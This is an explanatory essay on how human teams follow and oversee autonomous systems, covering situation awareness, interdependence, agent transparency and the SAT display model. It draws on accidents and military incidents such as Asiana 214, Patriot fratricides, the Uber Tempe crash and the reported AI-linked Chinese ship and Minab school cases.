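# How human teams understand joint action with autonomous systems

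## What it means to understand joint human-machine action

People and a machine act jointly when the course and result of the action depend on what both of them do. The machine is an autonomous system, or agent, if it chooses some of its own actions, and a robot if it also has a body. People who work with such a system in a rescue, on a battlefield or in a hospital have to follow what it is doing well enough to fit their own actions to it and to judge whether the combined effort still makes sense. Several fields study how they can do this. Human factors research examines how people work with equipment, robotics provides the machines, and explainable AI develops ways to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable.

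Many robots now in use are easy for a team to understand because a person steers them. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes a shop fire in May 2025 where the Limburg-Noord Fire Brigade in the Netherlands first used its remotely driven robot. The robot fought the fire from outside, then entered parts of the building that firefighters could not enter because of hazardous substances. The brigade would like a more autonomous robot, since remote driving gets harder as visibility drops and adds to an already heavy workload. But when a robot picks its own route, no operator has chosen it, so the team needs another way to know where the robot is going.

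### A robot on the stairs

Suppose a search robot of this more autonomous kind is working in a two-storey building full of smoke. An operator stands outside with a screen that shows the robot's position and camera image. A team leader is inside, searching the front rooms of the ground floor. Their commander wants the ground floor cleared before anyone goes up. The operator and team leader both expect the robot to continue along the ground-floor corridor, but it takes the stairs instead.

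The operator will probably ask first what the robot is doing. A dot that leaves the corridor on the screen could mean that the robot is climbing, or that the position signal has drifted. If the robot is climbing, the operator still does not know why. The thermal camera may have picked up something the size of a person on the upper floor, debris may be blocking the corridor, or the robot's map may be wrong. The cause affects what the robot will do next, since a robot going round an obstacle will come down again at the far end, while one tracking a heat source will stay upstairs until it finds it. Meanwhile, the corridor is unsearched, and the leader assumes the robot is taking care of it. The operator therefore also has to ask whether what the team is doing together still serves to get people out, which facts about the robot alone cannot settle.

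### Situation awareness and mental models

The usual vocabulary for such questions comes from Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher who defined three levels of situation awareness in 1988: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting their status in the near future. A leader who hears tracks on the staircase has reached the first level. The leader reaches the second by realising that the corridor is now uncovered, and the third by foreseeing that smoke will reach the end rooms before anyone has looked into them.

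Researchers often match these levels to questions about the machine. In a scheme by Sanneman and Shah that Verhagen discusses, information about what a system did supports perception, information about why it did it supports comprehension, and information about what it may do next supports projection. This match is convenient but imprecise, because comprehension in Endsley's sense is understanding what the situation means. The leader can understand that nobody is searching the corridor without knowing why the robot left it.

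*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022), a review by a US expert committee written with military operations in mind, cites 47 studies in which situation awareness predicted performance. That count excludes studies that looked for the link and did not find it. The review also distinguishes mental models from situation models. A mental model is a person's beliefs about how the machine behaves and what it can and cannot do, and it changes slowly. A situation model is the person's understanding of the current situation, which they must keep updating within the framework of their mental model.

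The surprise on the stairs may have come from a fault in the operator's mental model of the robot or in their picture of the current situation. Suppose the operator learned in training that the robot always finishes a floor before leaving it. If that belief is false, a better view of the robot's position will correct the operator's picture today, but the robot will surprise them in the same way at the next fire. If the operator knew that the robot breaks off a search when it detects a person, and only missed the detection, the mental model needs no correction. When nobody fills the gaps in people's mental models, they fill them themselves. Verhagen points out that people make sense of a machine's behaviour by ascribing goals and beliefs to it, as when an onlooker assumes that a robot entering a burning house wants to save somebody, and that without explanations they may well ascribe the wrong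 ones. Machines that keep learning in use make this worse, as the National Academies note, because a mental model that was accurate at the end of training can go out of date.

### How the team members depend on one another

How much this understanding matters depends on how the people and the robot rely on each other in their work. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014), which presents a method for designing robots as teammates, defines interdependence as the set of complementary relationships that parties rely on to manage their dependencies in a joint activity. In 1967, the organisation theorist James Thompson described three forms of interdependence, which he called pooled, sequential and reciprocal. Verhagen lists a fourth, team interdependence, which includes joint actions in the narrow sense. Each form requires more coordination than the one before it.

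| Kind | How the work fits together | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each party works alone and the results add up | The robot searches the corridor, the leader the front rooms |
| Sequential | One party waits until the other has finished | The leader enters a room only after the robot has tested the air |
| Reciprocal | The parties take turns on parts of one task | The robot maps up to a door, the leader opens it, the robot maps on |
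| Joint (team) | The parties work at the same time, sometimes on one movement | The robot and the leader carry a casualty between them |

The machine's turn up the stairs affects the team differently depending on how their work is linked. In pooled work, it leaves a gap that somebody can fill later if they know about it. In sequential work, the leader waits at a door for an air reading that will not come. If the leader and the machine were carrying a casualty together, the leader would notice at once, even without a display.

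Johnson and colleagues consider Thompson's types relevant but too coarse for a person and a machine working closely on one task, so they also distinguish required from optional interdependence. Interdependence is required when one party lacks the capacity to do the job alone. For example, the robot cannot open a fire door, so a person must. It is optional when either party could manage without it but the work goes faster or more safely with it, as with a warning to watch one's step or word that somebody is running late. They suggest that good teams differ from great ones mainly in how they handle optional interdependence, though they offer this as an observation, not a measured result. A message from the robot that it was leaving the corridor would have been optional in this sense, because the robot could climb without sending it.

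Relying on a partner to meet one need often creates another. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The dog makes up for the missing sight, but the person then has to control where the dog leads. Similarly, a fire crew that sends in a robot because the air is too dangerous for people then needs to know where the robot is and have a way to redirect it.

The same authors derive three requirements for a team from interdependence. Observability means that each party shows the others the relevant parts of its status and of its knowledge of the team, task and surroundings. Predictability means that each party acts regularly enough for the others to rely on its actions when they plan their own. Directability means that each party can steer what the others do and be steered by them, whether by an order or just a warning. All three apply in both directions, so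 the leader should be able to read the robot, and the robot should be able to pick up the leader's signals and take the leader's movements into account.

The robot on the stairs was partly observable, since the screen showed its position, but it was not predictable. It was directable if the operator could have called it back. An earlier paper, *How to make automated systems team players*, names only two basic characteristics, observability and directability. It treats foresight as part of observability, since users need to see both what automated agents are doing and what they will do next. Johnson and colleagues had reason to make predictability a separate requirement. They cite a field study by Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen of a science team that worked remotely with a robot in the desert. The scientists could not watch the robot carry out its commands, so they lacked the context to sort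 out problems. They also had trouble understanding why it had made certain decisions. Johnson and colleagues class this second difficulty as one of predictability, which makes sense if knowing why a robot did something lets a person foresee when it will do it again.

*Coactive Design* calls for only enough observability, predictability and directability to support the relationships the team relies on, and warns that too much information can be as big a problem as too little.

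### Transparency, explanation and what people make of them

The team needs observability and predictability. Transparency and explanation are ways of providing them, but the terminology is confusing. *A Two-Dimensional Explanation Framework to Classify AI as Incomprehensible, Interpretable, or Understandable* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2021) proposed a set of distinctions that Verhagen's dissertation returns to.

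In this scheme, a transparent system discloses its goals, beliefs, decisions and actions, along with facts about its design, such as its intended users. Explainability means clarifying what the system has disclosed by giving causes and showing how one element relates to another. A robot that sends the message "taking the stairs to the upper floor" is being transparent. If it adds that its thermal camera shows a person-sized heat source above the lobby, it has given an explanation.

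The other two terms concern the system's users. A system is interpretable insofar as users can assign a meaning to what it discloses and draw their own conclusions, and understandable insofar as they know how the disclosed elements relate to each other. Transparency makes a system interpretable, and explanation then makes it understandable. The two properties differ in how much the user has to infer. Verhagen and colleagues describe a rescue agent that discloses its goal of saving all children first. A teammate may infer that the area holds many children and few adults, when the goal actually rests on a norm that children are the most vulnerable. The teammate would then hold a false belief about the disaster, even though the disclosure was true and the inference reasonable.

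Designers can build transparency and explanations into a system, because the system provides these regardless of who is using it. They can only measure interpretability and understandability, which depend on a particular person's background and state of mind. The same message about a heat source may be quite clear to an operator who has trained with the robot for a month but mean little to a leader who first saw the robot that morning.

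Verhagen's scheme looks too strict about prediction. It holds that disclosure alone lets people control and direct a system, but that they need explanations to predict it, contest its decisions or trace their causes. A robot that shows its next thirty metres of route on the operator's screen makes that movement predictable without giving a reason. Verhagen allows, in discussing Sanneman and Shah, that a system which discloses its next action is only being transparent. An explanation lets people predict behaviour in more situations. Someone who knows that the robot breaks off a search when it detects a heat source can predict its behaviour in a building it has not yet entered. These relationships should be read as Verhagen presents them, as claims for experiments to test.

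Other authors use the same words differently. Verhagen collected definitions from the literature and found that writers had defined each of the four terms, at least once, by how understandable the system is to people. Some nearly reverse the terms. Rosenfeld and Richardson, for example, define explainability as the user's ability to understand an algorithm, and interpretation as the representation that makes this possible. The National Academies adopt a definition of transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system", which combines ideas that Verhagen divides among several terms. They then distinguish display transparency, which gives a live understanding of what the system is doing, from explainability, which looks back at the logic behind what it did. Endsley makes much the same distinction in *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, where transparency should be current and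 forward-looking and serves situation awareness, while explanation is mainly retrospective and builds mental models.

Verhagen classifies a message as an explanation by its content, while Endsley and the National Academies do so mostly by its timing and purpose. A reason that appears on the operator's screen while the robot is still on the stairs is an explanation under Verhagen's definition but could count as transparency under the other. The difference matters because an experiment that reports a benefit from "transparency" may have tested a display full of reasons and forecasts. Verhagen's division is easier to apply to a given message, but the division by time is also useful, because a leader working in smoke has little attention to spare for causes. The National Academies expect that in fast military operations people will decide largely from what a live display shows them, and that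 explanations will mostly help later, by improving their mental models.

### Explanation and justification

Suppose the robot's explanation is complete and correct. It left the corridor because it detected a probable person upstairs, and its software ranks a detected person above an unsearched room. The leader knows why the robot left but can still object that it should have stayed, since there may also be people in the corridor whom the sensors have not yet been able to detect.

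*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) uses a distinction from the philosophy of action to separate explaining an action from justifying it. A motivating reason is what moved an agent to act, and it explains the action whether or not the action was good. A normative reason counts in favour of the action and so helps to justify it. In one hypothetical example, a simple, fully transparent algorithm allocates donor organs on accepted criteria, but also lowers the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car. People would stop trusting this algorithm because they understood it. By contrast, people trust paracetamol, though science still lacks a full account of how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and institutions behind it. The paper concludes that understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, and that a reliable and justifiable model deserves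 trust even if nobody can explain it.

This is a persuasive account of why people accept a medicine or an allocation rule, but it applies less well to joint action. Unlike a patient taking paracetamol, the leader has to coordinate with the robot, and cannot decide whether to take the corridor or wait just from an assurance that the robot's choices are well founded on the whole. To decide that, the leader needs to know what the robot will do, and sometimes why. Justification instead helps people decide whether to let the action stand. It becomes pressing where people must answer for the result, a point stressed in debates over meaningful human control.

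People respond differently to justifications and explanations. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments, with a combined sample of 3,596, on robots that had to break one norm to keep another. Justifications that named the norms and values behind the robot's action reduced moral disapproval and restored its perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with the action. The experiments measured how observers saw the robot, not whether their trust was calibrated, meaning matched to the robot's reliability in the situation at hand. A well-phrased justification might restore trust in a robot that had chosen badly.

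### Understanding the robot and misjudging the action

A person can be right about all of this and still be wrong about what the team is doing. Suppose the operator knows that the robot is climbing, knows about the heat source, and correctly expects the robot to search the upper floor next. The operator thinks the leader is still on the ground floor and can take the corridor while the robot searches upstairs, so the arrangement seems sound. But a minute ago the leader heard knocking overhead and went up the rear staircase, and the radio call about it reached the commander but not the operator. The robot and the leader are now approaching the same casualty, and nobody is in the corridor.

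The change may also come from the commander, who learns that the roof is weakening and switches the aim from searching the building to getting everyone out. The robot continues towards the heat source, as its explanation predicted, and a leader who understands it perfectly may still follow it up to help. Alternatively, if neighbours report that the missing family sleeps upstairs, the commander may decide to clear the upper floor first, making a detour that looked like a fault the best move available. The robot does the same thing in both cases, but the purpose against which the team has to judge it, which soldiers call the commander's intent, has changed.

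Endsley divides what a human-AI team must be aware of into the taskwork, the agent and the teamwork. In the building, these would roughly be the state of the fire and the search, the state of the robot, and who is doing what for whom. The operator was well informed about the robot but wrong about the teamwork. According to the National Academies, awareness of the teamwork now needs more updating than it used to. Goals, assignments and plans once stayed fixed long enough for people to rely on a mental model of them, but where people and machines trade tasks as they work, each member has to continuously track all three, along with the condition of the other members.

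Team members do not all have to track the same things. The National Academies distinguish team situation awareness, in which each member knows what they need to know for their own job, from shared situation awareness, in which members have the same understanding of matters common to their jobs. The operator needs to know the robot's battery level and the leader does not, but both need to know which floor each of them is covering. Shared understanding in this sense means having beliefs about the situation, the plan and one another that are correct and compatible as far as the tasks require. Johnson and colleagues make the related point that the relationships between partners determine what belongs in their common ground, the knowledge and assumptions on which they build joint activity.

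Verhagen's framework leaves out differences of role, such as that between a commander and a supervisor, and people who wrongly believe they understand a system. The operator outside the building is close to the second case, and nothing the robot discloses about itself would reveal the mistake. A fuller account of the heat source would only have made the operator more confident in the arrangement. Showing the leader's position on the same screen as the robot's would have revealed that the corridor was empty.

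## How teams lose track of their machines

The fire crew's robot is invented, but investigators have reconstructed real accidents in which people misread a machine they were working with. In several, the machine worked as designed, but someone nearby expected it to do something else. Much of the early evidence comes from airliners, which had capable automation long before most workplaces did and carry recorders that log what it did second by second.

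### An airliner that stopped holding its speed

In a 1989 study for NASA, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener reported that crews of highly automated airliners commonly asked what the autopilot was doing, why it was doing that, and what it would do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied such crews through the 1990s, added the question of how the aircraft had got into its current mode. A mode is a setting that changes how a machine responds to the same input or situation. A pilot who is confused about the mode can take an action that would be right in another mode but is dangerous in the current one.

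Sarter and Woods use the term "automation surprise" for the moment when a crew finds that the automation has done something they did not expect or failed to do something they were counting on. On their account, surprises become likely when a machine can act without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their mental model of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it will do next. Mode changes are a common source because they can happen as a side effect, as when a pilot moves one control and this changes the behaviour of a system the pilot was not thinking about.

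This happened on 6 July 2013 to the crew of Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco in clear weather. An experienced captain who was still learning the 777 was flying, with an instructor beside him and a third pilot behind. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence in its 2014 report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*. The aircraft was too high, so the captain selected an autopilot mode called flight level change to descend faster. But the crew had already set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. Because the aircraft was below that height, the autopilot began a climb. The captain disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which had been controlling the aircraft's speed, into a mode called HOLD, in which it leaves the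 levers where the pilot puts them.

None of the three pilots noticed the change. The captain believed that the autothrottle would keep the aircraft from getting too slow. In many situations the 777's autothrottle can re-engage by itself when speed drops too far, but it does not do so from HOLD. The word HOLD was on the main display in front of each pilot, with a green box around it for the first ten seconds. The same display showed the airspeed, which fell from a target of 137 knots to little more than 100 in roughly the last half minute. At about 200 feet the crew realised that they were low and slow. They tried to climb away only below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so. The tail struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 307 people on board died.

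The NTSB put the crew's handling of the descent first among the causes. The others were the unintended loss of automatic speed control, poor monitoring of airspeed and the late decision to climb away. It said fatigue contributed, as did the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately. An American test pilot had objected to the same behaviour in the Boeing 787's autothrottle some years earlier, during that aircraft's certification.

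By Verhagen's definitions the aircraft had been transparent, since it disclosed its mode, but the captain did not know how HOLD affected the airspeed. An explanation would plausibly have helped, but it belonged in the classroom or the simulator, because a pilot who is too high and a minute from landing has no time to study the logic of an autothrottle. A fuller mode display might also have gone unread. In a simulator study published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens tracked the eyes of twenty Boeing 747-400 pilots. The pilots looked at speed, height and heading far more than at the mode indications and often missed automatic mode changes. Some looked at a new mode without working out what it implied. The NTSB asked for better training and for a warning triggered by the consequence rather than the mode, to alert a crew when the aircraft was running out of speed and height for its phase of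 flight.

### A Tornado on the screen as a missile

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software classifies them as, for example, aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The crew see each object's class as a symbol on a screen. Depending on how they have set the system, either they approve each launch or it fires unless they stop it.

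In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As it descended, a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery. The crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer, and got no reply. They believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. They fired one missile, which killed both airmen, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

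The Royal Air Force board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the crew had followed their rules and that the symbol on the screen had met every criterion for a launch. But the criteria were too broad. The Army had written them to catch the many kinds of anti-radiation missile in use around the world, rather than the weapons Iraq was thought to have, and a fast aircraft coming down to land could also meet them. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power, perhaps without a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for one identification mode. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

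The crew therefore lacked some of what they needed in their cabin, but they did have time. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Their training, however, had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms.

Ten days later Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. It found that the identification equipment had performed poorly, that air-defence units lacked a common picture of the sky, and that the operating procedures were largely automatic, with operators trained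 to trust the software. Those procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war Iraq launched few missiles and the sky was full of friendly aircraft. The task force wanted procedures that gave operators more oversight and control over the system.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, put more weight on training. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) he argued that automation had turned the crews into supervisors of a complicated machine, which takes more expertise than operating a simpler one, and that the Army had trained them mainly to follow drills. He also pointed out that tests before the war had exposed problems with classification.

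If the screen had shown that the track got its symbol because it was descending steeply at high speed and not answering, and that some aircraft also fit that description, an expert crew might have doubted the symbol and waited a few seconds. The crew in Kuwait would still have had no way to resolve the doubt, and a rule would still have let them fire. Tighter criteria, the missing codes and a working link to headquarters would each have helped more than an explanation on the screen.

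### A warning one fifth of a second before impact

The Patriot crew at least got a classification they could act on, but the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, got nothing from the machine on the evening of 18 March 2018 until the accident had almost begun. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system. Lawless (2022) notes in *Toward a Physics of Interdependence for Autonomous Human-Machine Systems* that it was on its second loop of a fixed route. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crossing. The NTSB's 2019 report on the collision reconstructs how the system classified her as the car approached at about 44 miles per hour.

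| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as stationary and outside the car's path |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Placed her in the next lane, either still or moving along it |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Still placed her outside the car's path |
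| 1.5 | Unknown object | Found her partly in the path and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Found her fully in the path and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Ended the delay, began to slow the car and sounded an alert |

Each time the software reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded the positions it had recorded under the old class, so it could not track the person's steady movement from left to right. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Uber's engineers had deliberately added the one-second delay because they had found that false alarms could make the car brake violently. The delay gave the system time to check the danger and the operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when it began.

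The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was relying on the car to drive. A television programme was streaming on her phone, and she had spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. She looked up about a second before the impact and took the wheel just before it. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak supervision of its operators and poor assessment of risk as contributing factors. Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier.

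Lawless treats the car and its operator as a team of two, and concludes that machines in such teams must be able to alert their human partners when they detect a change that affects the team's performance. In Tempe, a tone at the second or third change of class would have given Vasquez two or three seconds to look up. It would have meant only that the system could not consistently identify what was ahead, but there was no time for an explanation of the classifier to be useful. False alarms, the problem that led Uber to adopt the delay, would also be a problem for such a tone. A system that is often unsure would sound it often, and operators learn to ignore alarms that usually mean nothing. Uber later removed the delay, made the software keep an object's history when its class changed, and put two people back in each car. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

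Official investigations such as these establish the sequence of events more reliably than what people believed at the time. Recorders log when an autothrottle changed mode or a radar first detected a pedestrian, so investigators do not have to rely on memory for those facts. The Asiana pilots described their beliefs in interviews, after they knew how the flight had ended. Accident reports also start from failures and leave out the days when the same equipment caused no harm. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot units, and worked out that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The inquiries do not show how often crews saw a wrong symbol and held their fire, so no one can calculate from them how dangerous the display was.

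A claim that some measure would have prevented an accident is also usually a judgement, unless somebody reruns the event. Volvo did this for the Tempe crash, simulating twenty variations of Herzberg's movements with its own emergency braking working. Uber had switched that braking off whenever the experimental system was driving. In the simulations, the car avoided her in seventeen cases and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. Nobody has run a similar test of whether a clearer display would have prevented the crash.

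### The Chinese ship and the missing trail

No official findings are available for the next case. In September 2026, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode. Other outlets mostly repeated CNN's account, so they add little evidence.

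According to the fullest of these retellings, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command queried an AI chatbot using intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly drew on both public sources and classified signals intelligence to work out what was on board. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up its answer as an intelligence report in the usual format, and the report went out. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship and military aircraft took off. Officials called off the operation only after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. CNN could not learn what the ship was carrying. One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", which is one person's estimate of how China would have reacted.

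Accounts differ on who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits a special operations analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report. In Schuler's account, the analyst used the chatbot and unnamed officials caught the mistake. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, writes that it is still unclear how the error was discovered. The military has not clarified what happened. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had not replied when The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) went online.

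If the main outline is right, the people preparing to board were relying on a document, whereas the pilots and operators in the earlier cases had misread a machine in front of them. The document's origin had become harder to see each time it changed hands. When the chatbot merged several sources into one conclusion, a reader could no longer easily tell which of them supported the claim about the cargo. Rewriting that conclusion in the standard format removed the signs that a chatbot had reached it. Readers of the circulated report were then far removed from the one person who knew how it had come about. Archivists and intelligence officers call the record of where something came from its provenance, and the chain of people and software seems to have lost it here. Everyone further along could then hold the same belief and be reassured by the agreement, although they had all got it from one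 query.

Jacquelyn Schneider directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and was once an Air Force intelligence officer. She told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to ask where their data came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while having "so much less visibility into where the data is coming from". Keating calls the episode an apparent textbook case of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated information too much and miss problems that the system has not flagged. That may be right, but CNN's account does not establish what the analyst knew or checked. The mistake would be automation bias if the analyst saw contrary evidence and ignored it, but not if the analyst had no such evidence or no time to look for it.

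More disclosure would more plausibly have stopped the error from spreading in this case than in any of the earlier ones. Officials stopped the operation by going back to the underlying intelligence. If the report had linked its claim about the cargo to the manifest entry or the intercept behind it, its first readers could have checked the source too, and a label showing that a chatbot had drawn the conclusion would have given them a reason to check. A written justification from the chatbot might have made matters worse, because the chatbot would have based it on the same misreading. Defense One (2026) cites research from Wharton in which people relied on a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. Links help only readers who follow them, and somebody has to be responsible for doing so. CNN found that different parts of the US military use different AI tools under different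 safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output.

### Old data and the school at Minab

The strike on a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, shows another form of the same problem. A correction existed but never reached the people who chose the targets, whereas in the case of the ship a false claim was passed on without its origin. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. It was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to Frankel (2026), in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

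The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military. Satellite pictures showed new walls and separate entrances by 2017 and playground markings in 2018. In 2019 an analyst noticed and recorded the changes. But The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the analyst's software had no link to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times afterwards, and nobody updated the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual input, and its replacement is years late. Military Times reported that sources briefed on the preliminary findings gave CNN a similar account, saying Central Command had built the target coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

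The accounts agree about the age of the data but disagree about Maven, the Palantir targeting software that military staff use to combine intelligence, plan strikes and rank targets. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that, according to former officers and people familiar with the campaign, the site came from a target list that people had compiled over many years. In this account, AI was used mainly to find unknown or moving targets, and might have been better than the analysts at comparing old and new pictures. The Decoder, by contrast, describes a version of Maven with Anthropic's Claude model built in, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

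A later Bloomberg investigation, citing officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, gave Maven a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the investigation, but its headline overstates the findings, because the officials listed overreliance on AI as one of several contributing factors. Another was the loss of staff. The Pentagon had cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90 per cent, Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from these offices had reviewed the site. The campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, and Maven had reduced the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

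According to the same summary, some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Both statements can be true. The staff would then have wrongly believed that the machine performed a check its maker had never assigned to it, and they may have looked less carefully as a result. This could also help reconcile the two sides of the dispute, since people could have put the school on the list by mistake, as Albergotti's sources maintain, and a fast system that they trusted to catch mistakes could have processed it without flagging the error.

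If reviewers saw a target without the date of its imagery, showing the date would have been a simple and probably useful form of transparency. But Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence. The claim is hard to check, and Press TV, which is Iranian state media, has an interest in making it. If the report is accurate, the commanders had the warnings and bypassed them because of the pace of the campaign or their own priorities. Explaining why Maven ranked one target above another would not have helped in either case, since the ranking could have been sensible if the building were still a naval facility.

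The Pentagon's findings might settle some of this. Lawmakers demanded their release in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) relayed from Bloomberg that the Pentagon's report had been nearly finished for months and would stay unpublished until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Palantir has meanwhile given Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. It could have caught the error at Minab from newer satellite pictures, if it had access to them. To find the analyst's 2019 note, it would also need a connection to the software the analyst wrote it in.

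## Displays that show state, reasons and forecasts

Palantir's new function for Maven flags intelligence that does not fit together, which helps with the kinds of mismatch its designers anticipated. For other kinds, people have to notice that a machine's choice does not suit the situation, and they need information on the screen to judge this. In 2014 a group centered on the US Army Research Laboratory proposed what an agent's display should contain, and it later ran many of the experiments on whether such displays work.

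### Three levels of information

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, set out the scheme, which researchers usually call the SAT model. They define transparency as the quality of an interface that lets an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. That is broader than Verhagen's definition, since it includes reasons. The model sorts what a display can show into three levels, borrowed from Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. For the robot that left the corridor and took the stairs, they might look like this:

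| Level | What it covers | What the operator's screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's state, goals and proposed action | On the stairs, going up. Goal: find people. Next: search the room above the lobby |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it took into account | Person-sized heat source above the lobby. A detected person ranks above an unsearched room. Corridor is passable |
| 3 | The outcome it expects and how uncertain that is | Arrival in about a minute. Source may be a person or hot equipment. Corridor unsearched for at least five minutes |

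Level 1 would show the operator that the robot is climbing and that its position signal has not drifted. Level 2 would rule out a blocked corridor as the cause. The last entry, about the corridor, is probably the most useful to the commander. It is also easy to leave out, because a designer listing the robot's own predictions may stop at what happens upstairs.

In Endsley's account, each level of awareness builds on the one below, but the levels of the SAT model are separate kinds of information, so a display can leave one out. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome, levels 1 and 3. In the fire example, an operator outside the building doesn't need to read the ranking rule to see that the corridor is uncovered. But in most of the later experiments, each display added a level to the one before, so they provide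 little evidence about showing only levels 1 and 3.

More information takes longer to read, so the 2014 report favours graphics that people can take in at a glance. A planned route can appear on the map as a dashed line that becomes solid once the operator approves it. For an operator with several vehicles, Kilgore and Voshell proposed using larger icons for vehicles that can reach the target sooner and fainter icons for those that lack the right equipment. The operator can then see why the agent did not choose the closest vehicle.

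Uncertainty is harder to show. People misjudge probabilities near the ends of the scale. For example, a rise from 95 to 99 per cent looks small, though the odds go from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues recommend ranges and graphics over single numbers, though they admit the literature is unclear about the best method. They cite a study of automated air traffic control by Bass and colleagues, in which showing the noise in each aircraft's speed and heading worked better than giving the system's probability estimate, even with the logic behind it. Adding the aircraft's projected paths did not make people significantly more accurate.

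The report states firmly that a transparent display should not be expected to raise trust. If the agent is unreliable, a good display will reveal that, and people should trust the agent less. The important thing is whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Accepting good advice is called proper use, and rejecting it is disuse. Accepting bad advice is misuse, and rejecting it is a correct rejection. A display that only made people more willing to accept any advice would raise both proper use and misuse, so an experiment has to report both to show whether the display improved people's judgement.

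### A version that runs both ways

In the original model, all the information flows from the agent to the person. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) argued that this was not enough for complex military work and proposed a dynamic version, in which people and agents tell each other their goals, reasoning and projections, as well as who is responsible for what. When the agent changes its plan, the relevant constraints and the expected outcome change too, and when a forecast fails, the agent makes another plan. People have more control than the agent, because they can intervene in its decisions, while it can only provide information that may influence theirs.

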